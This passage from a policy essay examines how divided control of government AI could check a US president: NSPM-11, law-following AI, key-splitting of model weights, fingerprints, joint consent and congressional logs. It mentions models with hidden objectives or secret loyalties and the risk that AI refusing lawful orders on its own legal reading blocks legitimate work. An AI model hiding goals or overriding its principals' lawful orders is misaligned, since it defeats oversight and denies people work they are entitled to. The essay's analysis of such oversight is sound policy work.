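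NSPM-11 requires agencies to buy from several companies, which should make their errors less alike, but its model exchanges could make them more alike. The NSA and the Pentagon are also to propose standard testing methods together with the Director of National Intelligence. Standard tests make results easier to compare, but every agency could overlook a flaw that the tests miss.

A shared model would also make agencies more alike in whether they carry out an order. With four independent agencies that each comply half the time, the earlier figures gave an order a 6 percent chance of success if it needs all of them and 94 percent if it needs any one of them. If the decision instead rests with one model they all use, and that model has a 50 percent chance of carrying out the order, both figures become 50 percent. One model that reliably refused unlawful orders would therefore be a strong check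 on a president who could otherwise look for an agency willing to comply. But if the White House could alter that model, it would gain the compliance of all four agencies at once.

### Could the AI itself refuse?

O'Keefe and others proposed in 2025 that developers should build AI agents to refuse illegal actions, even when these would serve the person giving the orders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the proposal builds on the ordinary law of agency, which assumes that people who act for somebody else still have to obey the law. An accountant can't excuse fraud by saying the client asked for it. If AI replaced a civil servant who would have refused an unlawful order, a law-following system could refuse it instead.

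Whether an AI system would run the protest search would depend largely on whose interpretation of the law it followed. If it followed the attorney general's, as Trump's 2025 order requires of federal employees, it would run the search. If it relied on its own interpretation, it might refuse, but it might also refuse lawful orders in every office that used it. Developers could instead make it wait for a court to settle any serious legal dispute. Waiting would suit a search of citizens' records but could be dangerous during a cyberattack.

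It may also not be enough for AI to obey existing law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that lawmakers wrote most laws for people, and that something harmless when a person does it may be harmful when AI does it at great speed or scale. A police officer who recognises a neighbour at a rally does nothing wrong, but a system that recognised everybody at every rally could do far more harm, even if it broke none of the rules written for the officer. Some laws also depend on intent, a concept that is hard to apply to software.

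Refusal by military AI raises harder problems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war in the past, and asks whether AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons could allow the kind of disobedience that human control allowed. It suggests that countries might have good reason to insist that their adversaries keep people in control. But a commander may reasonably worry that an enemy could learn to trigger an AI system's refusals.

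Forethought urges developers to write rules against helping with coups into the documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic did something similar in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. The constitution notes that illegitimate seizures of power have usually needed many people's help, and it asks Claude to refuse such help, as a soldier or official might, even if Anthropic requests it. It also discourages Claude, at least for now, from reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, so Claude might decline to run the protest search but wouldn't tell Congress about it. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec ruled out using its models for mass surveillance or persecution.

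These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but training doesn't always succeed. The rules also may not apply to every version of a model. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-purpose models, but the company also has models for specialised uses. Developers have already given versions with weakened safeguards to CAISI for testing, so giving a government a more compliant model would not be technically new.

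One model's refusal matters less if the government buys from several companies. If eight suppliers' models could each run the protest search, and each had an independent 50 percent chance of refusing, at least one would run it 99.6 percent of the time. The companies' rules overlap, so the refusals probably wouldn't be independent. But the president would need only one model that complied, and it could be an open-weight model. Rozenshtein noted that Meta could not have stopped DOGE from using Llama.

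### Should companies be able to limit the government's use?

NSPM-11 requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. It also bars companies from substantially altering such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies can enforce this through contracts or other means. The rule followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

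The rule clearly prohibits a remote off switch, but it is less clear whether it prohibits refusals that a company trained into a model before delivery. An agency that bought such a model would have accepted its limits, and the company wouldn't be interfering with it afterwards. But the same part of the memorandum requires systems to be "steerable", which it defines as having internal behaviour that can be shaped towards given objectives. The Pentagon could read this as a right to train the refusals out.

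The government has good reasons to want this control. Suppose soldiers rely on a model to detect incoming missiles, and the head of the company that built it turns against the war and switches it off. Soldiers could die because of a decision by someone who was never elected and whom no general could overrule. Secret loyalties are also a danger with companies, since the people who build a model have the best opportunity to hide something in it. Goldsmith made a related point when he asked Rozenshtein why stronger presidential control would amount to dictatorship if the president was elected and the AI obeyed the law.

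A company that states its limits before signing a contract has much less power over the government than one that can switch off a model during a battle, because the Pentagon can read the terms and buy from somebody else. Yet under NSPM-11 either kind of company could lose its contracts. Breaking Defense noted that the memorandum's exceptions could allow the NSA to keep using Anthropic's Mythos. So a company with an unusually good model may be able to insist on limits that its competitors can't, at least until one of them catches up.

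If companies can't limit the government's use of AI, somebody else has to decide which uses are lawful. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA data scientist who lost his security clearance in 2025, thinks the memorandum settles who controls a system after delivery but leaves open whether companies, the executive branch, the courts or Congress should define unlawful surveillance. He wants Congress to do it. In the same piece, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, supports the memorandum's approach of making commanders and agency heads answerable for how their organisations use AI. But he thinks this works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks and balances. The president can remove any of these commanders and agency heads from their posts.

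## What arrangements would make agency rivalry a stronger check?

A check on the president has to keep working after the president replaces the official who refused. Most arrangements that divided AI work among agencies in 2026 would not, because Trump made them by executive order or memorandum and could change them the same way. Legislators and researchers have proposed more durable ones. Some would divide the power to direct a model or to stop it, while others would only make sure people outside the executive branch know what it is doing.

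### Writing an agency's duties and budget into law

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, shows how easily White House staff can absorb an office not established by statute. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, created it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In April 2026 officials fired a new director within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. Lutnick also invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage the office. By October the administration was planning to have three senior CAISI officials report to them, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce.

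CAISI's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics of the new reporting line feared that the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings. Others thought being closer to Trump might bring it more money.

A law could give the office duties that a president couldn't cancel or move by order. On June 25 the House Science Committee advanced a bill to do this and to authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would require the commerce secretary to set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation within 60 days (House Science Committee, 2026). But Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, and the centre's staff would work for the secretary, who works for the president.

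The FRONTIER Act, a House bill with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, would also give state attorneys general a role. It went to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). AI developers would have to report serious safety incidents to a new under secretary at Commerce. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports too, and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The bill would therefore give officials the president can't dismiss information about dangerous models and some power to stop them. But its duties fall on developers, so it would probably not reveal what the Pentagon did with its own copy of a model.

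A statute can also lock in a bad division of work. If Congress had written the May 2026 draft order into law, it might have needed another law to shorten the 90-day access period. An expiry date would force Congress to revisit the arrangement, but a president who disliked it could wait for it to lapse.

The president would also have to sign the bill, or two-thirds of each chamber would have to override a veto. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* recommends adding such measures to the defence and intelligence bills that Congress has to pass every year. A president is less likely to veto the whole defence bill over a few pages about AI.

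### Protecting the people who test models

According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey's Executor Overturned* (2026), *Trump v. Slaughter* means Congress can no longer protect the head of an AI regulator from dismissal. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the dissenting justices thought even the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had lost its protection.

A body that only tested models might have a better case for independence from the president than one that licensed them. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, quoted by Talking Points Memo, describes the new rule as holding that an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties. An office that examined the government's own models and could not punish anybody might not do that. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that some offices lack executive power, but his examples were courts and the Federal Reserve, according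 to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). It is therefore unclear whether a testing office would qualify.

Career testers are easier to protect, because the courts still let Congress restrict the dismissal of lower-ranking officials. A law could keep them out of Schedule Policy/Career, the category without the usual job protections. It might even protect the FRONTIER Act's under secretary, because that official would report to a superior. But *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates this post in one line of its definitions, which specifies only that the commerce secretary appoints the under secretary.

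Fixed terms alone offer little protection. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would create an AI Risk Board to work out which abilities make a model dangerous. The heads of NIST, Commerce, the Treasury, the NSA and the cyber agency CISA would each choose members, and the commerce secretary would add outside experts. Members would serve terms of "not longer than 3 years", with no minimum. The secretary could also force a member off the board by deciding that the person shouldn't see classified information.

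Testers could instead work for Congress. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is Congress's auditor, and the president can't dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term. Forethought wants the GAO to have more capacity to audit AI in national security. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court held that Congress can't give executive power to an official it can remove. The GAO could therefore report that a model was unsafe but could not stop an agency from using it.

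Testers who are protected from dismissal can also be wrong, and they are then hard to replace. Protecting their findings may be more useful. If test results had to go to Congress and the White House at the same time, Congress would still have them even if the tester were later dismissed.

### Requiring two departments to agree

Joint consent would divide the power to direct a government model by requiring two departments to agree in writing before anyone used it for certain purposes. These might include bulk searches of Americans' records and any use of the model without its safeguards. Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups has perhaps the closest published design. It suggests requiring several people's permission to use models without safeguards, and making large groups of autonomous weapons obey only orders that several people have approved. Bigger changes of objective would need more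 approvals, and perhaps a court could veto unlawful orders.

Requiring approval from two cabinet secretaries is a weak check, because the president can dismiss both. If each secretary or replacement has an even chance of agreeing, and the president is willing to try three people at each department, the order goes ahead 77 percent of the time. Forethought suggests that the legislature could be required to approve removals from a project's top posts. The Supreme Court rejected that kind of rule for executive officers a century ago in *Myers*.

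At least one approver therefore has to be somebody the president can't dismiss. American law already requires this for foreign-intelligence wiretaps inside the country. A senior security official certifies the request, the attorney general approves it, and a judge on the secret surveillance court decides whether to allow it. The target must be a foreign power or its agent, and the judge can't treat an American as one solely because of activities the First Amendment protects. In an emergency the attorney general can start the wiretap first and apply to the court within seven days. A foreign government could also hold a veto. Forethought cites as a model the wartime Quebec Agreement, which gave Britain a veto over the use of the atomic bomb, though Britain gave it up within five years.

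Encryption could make joint consent hard to ignore. Engineers would encrypt the model's weights and split the key between two departments, so that neither could run the model alone. They could instead split the key among three departments and let any two unlock the weights. The model would then stay usable if one department lost its part, but the president could also get around one department's refusal by turning to the other two. If each department independently agrees 80 percent of the time, an order that needs both departments in the first arrangement gets through 64 percent of the time, and one that needs any two of three gets through about 90 percent of the time.

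### Separate holders for weights, compute and testing

Splitting the decryption key is pointless if somebody already has an unencrypted copy of the weights. One remedy is to give different jobs to different agencies. An Energy Department laboratory could store the weights, the Pentagon could supply the compute, and CAISI could test the model. This would divide the powers to access the model, direct it and find out what it does.

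Forethought proposes a similar separation inside AI projects. One team would write the rules for a model's behaviour, another would turn them into training data and a third would train the model, so that nobody could secretly make it loyal to one person without help from the other teams. Forethought also suggests storing, in several places, a digital fingerprint of the finished weights, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters them. If CAISI held the fingerprint of the version it had tested, it could check whether the Pentagon was running the same one.

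Trump could order the opposite arrangement at any time, and NSPM-11 already directs the agencies to exchange models. A statute could stop him from doing this by memorandum, but he would still control all three holders. A company or a laboratory contractor would be a stronger holder because he could not dismiss its staff. Congress would then have to override NSPM-11's rule against companies blocking systems that American forces depend on.

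Warner's bill would move in the other direction. It is meant to improve testing, but it would give the president's subordinates the weights of every frontier model released in the country. Developers would have to give the NSA access to each model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. Those that did not would have seven days to comply after a warning, then face fines of at least $100,000 a day. The NSA would also run a test centre that other agencies could pay to use, which could help them catch the NSA's mistakes.

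Testers could work on the holder's premises instead of taking a copy away, but they would need more than the ability to question the model. In an experiment that Forethought cites, teams that had a model's training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. Separation also slows down routine work, because every software fix that changed the weights would change the fingerprint, and CAISI would have to test the model again.

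### Sending records to Congress

Congress can learn about a secret use of AI without having to approve it first. Forethought's policy proposals would require agencies to log their AI use and treat the logs as federal records. The government would have to keep these logs itself, because its contracts often forbid AI companies from keeping any data. Software would flag suspicious uses to a court or a congressional committee, and national security whistleblowers could go to Congress more easily. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether agencies' AI systems could send committees updates in real time, or whether a separate AI could audit those systems without revealing secrets.

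This would divide only access to information. A president couldn't lawfully destroy the logs if a statute protected them, but could try to control who saw them. The Justice Department has argued that the president may review what subordinate officials tell Congress. For covert operations abroad, the law already lets presidents limit notice to eight congressional leaders in extraordinary circumstances. Reports that went to several committees, and to both parties on each, would be harder to suppress. The agency's inspector general should get them too, but shouldn't be the only recipient, because inspectors general can be dismissed, as happened in 2025.

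Congressional committees could get more reports than they can review. If agencies used AI a million times a day and the software flagged one use in a thousand, the committees would get 1,000 alerts a day. They would do better to ask for reports on every bulk search of Americans' records and only a sample of the rest. Wider access also makes leaks more likely, including leaks of lawful operations.

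Members of Congress may also do nothing with what they learn. In 2002 they had access to the dissents about Iraq's aluminium tubes and still voted for war. But if they had known in 1970 that the CIA was opening Americans' mail, an investigation could have begun years earlier.

### One national project or several?

All of these arrangements would be easier to get around if the government merged the AI companies into one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several competing ones in terms of power concentration, racing, and the protection of model weights from theft.

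On the question of power, the note argues against a single project. Competitors have the knowledge and the motive to expose one another's misconduct, and they sell AI to the rest of the world because they need customers. A merged project would have no American rival to expose its misconduct or to sell AI to other countries. It would also be closer to the government, because a president can supervise one project more closely than five. Congress could require the project to share its models and accept checks, but these policy choices would be easier to reverse than competition between companies.

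Whether a single American AI project would reduce racing depends partly on China. It would end the race between American companies, which might otherwise cut corners on safety, but it might also prompt China to combine its own projects and speed up. Regulation could slow several American companies without merging them, and companies sometimes compete to look safer.

The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to guard and could get the government's best protection, but it would be a more valuable target and might attract earlier and more serious attacks. A critic could reply that a thief needs to break into only the weakest of several projects. Each extra project also adds people who might leak or spy.

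Forethought's best guess is that a single project would probably be harmful, mainly because it would concentrate power, but it is very uncertain about this. It also puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent. Someone who thinks that risk is much higher might accept more concentrated power for a better chance of slowing AI development. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against a single project, concedes that separate developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

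In one intermediate design, a central project would train and test the most capable models, then have to share slightly weaker ones with companies that would adapt and sell them. In another, several companies would compete but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. If that body were a federal agency, the president could dismiss its head after *Slaughter*, so he would gain considerable power over which company moved ahead.

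For the narrower question of checking a president, several projects look better than one because they leave weights, compute and expertise with people he can't dismiss. The government could also use one company's model to check another's, and Forethought recommends several suppliers of military AI so that no single supplier could subvert all of it. But the president needs only one model that will comply, so having several developers is most useful when combined with a rule that applies to whichever model the government chooses.

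### The protest search under a stronger design

Suppose Congress combined some of these proposals in a defence bill. The new rules would cover any federal office, including the White House staff, that wanted to use AI to search Americans' records in bulk. The table shows who would have to act before the president's search for protest organisers could begin.

| Who must act | What they control | What if the president dismisses them? |
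|---|---|---|
| Defense secretary | Compute and half of the key to the weights | A successor can agree |
| Energy secretary | The encrypted weights and the other half of the key | A successor can agree, but only after 30 days |
| Surveillance court judge | Permission to search the records | The president can't dismiss a judge |
| NSA director | The NSA's records | A successor still needs the judge's order |
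| CAISI's career testers | A check that the model is the tested version and that its log is on | They can appeal; replacements can do the check |

Each request would go automatically to the Pentagon's inspector general and to the senior Republican and Democrat on each of the House and Senate intelligence, armed services and judiciary committees.

In the original case, the defense secretary and the attorney general both supported the search. Requiring only those two to agree would have changed nothing, so the choice of the second department matters. Under this design, the energy secretary must also agree, and she refuses after listening to the laboratory scientists who think the search is unlawful.

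The president dismisses the official who refused the request, and her deputy is ready to approve it the next morning. The law makes the deputy wait 30 days because she left office while the request was pending. It doesn't restrict the dismissal, which should make it easier to defend in court than a rule protecting her job. The president's lawyers could still argue that it penalises him for using his removal power, and no court has ruled on a provision like this. Meanwhile, twelve members of Congress know about both the request and the refusal.

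After 30 days the acting secretary signs, and the request goes to the judge. The bill extends the wiretap standard to AI searches of records that the government already holds. The administration would have to show that the people it wanted to search for were foreign agents, and organising a protest wouldn't be enough. If it had evidence that a foreign government was paying three of the organisers, the judge could allow a search limited to those three. Otherwise the judge would refuse.

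The president could still order the search. But the NSA's lawyers could now cite a judge's ruling instead of only their own opinion, and the attorney general's approval would offer much less protection to anyone who obeyed. The president could promise pardons and might find people willing to take the risk, but the committees would already be asking questions.

If Congress drafted the rules badly, they would be easier to get around. The Pentagon could buy phone location data from a commercial broker and search it with an open-weight model, without needing the NSA's records or the laboratory's key. Forethought wants to close this gap in surveillance law. The requirement for a judge's order would have to apply to the search itself, whoever supplied the data and the model. Even then, a few officials using an unlogged computer could break the law without triggering a report, and Congress would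 need one of them to come forward.

### Speed, theft, lawful orders and blame

An approval system could be disastrous in a crisis if, for example, officials had to wait for two secretaries and a judge before using AI to repair hospital networks that hackers were shutting down. The simplest answer is to keep the list of uses that need consent short and leave network defence off it. For the uses that remain on it, Congress could copy the emergency rule for wiretaps and let officials act first and go to court within seven days. That would be dangerous for the protest search, because the president could have a list of organisers within hours. Searches like that would still need approval first, so a judge would have to be available at any hour.

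Forethought accepts that safeguards may slow the government's adoption of AI, and that a democracy also has to survive foreign competition. Joint consent would cause the most delay, while automatic logs would cause very little.

The risk of theft depends on whether the agencies hold separate copies of the model's weights or separate keys to one encrypted copy. Suppose each agency has a 10 percent chance of a serious security failure in a year, independently of the other. If both keep readable copies, a thief has a 19 percent chance of getting the weights. If the thief needs keys from both agencies, the chance is 1 percent. These figures are illustrative, and the weights are more exposed once the model is running, but dividing the keys still looks safer than copying the weights. Having several developers doesn't solve this problem, because each has its own weights to protect.

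Joint consent would also block some lawful orders. An energy secretary might refuse a justified search out of excessive caution or to win a budget dispute. The law could require her to give written reasons within 72 hours and let the defense secretary ask the judge to overrule her. But the energy secretary would then lose her veto over searches the judge considered lawful.

Most of these rules should apply only to starting a use of AI, not to stopping one. A president who had promised to end AI targeting could then do so without anyone's consent, and officials who liked the system couldn't use the approval process to keep it. Giving many people the power to stop a model would be riskier. If any of three departments could switch off a missile defence system, a mistake at one could kill soldiers. For systems like that, the power to stop should stay with the military chain of command.

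Several approvers can also blame one another if something goes wrong, which was part of Roberts's argument for putting one person in charge. Signed approvals and a permanent log would at least show who had agreed to what. Congress could see these records immediately, but voters could not use them to judge the president while they stayed secret. A law could require publication after a few years unless a court agreed to a longer delay, though the president might have left office by then.
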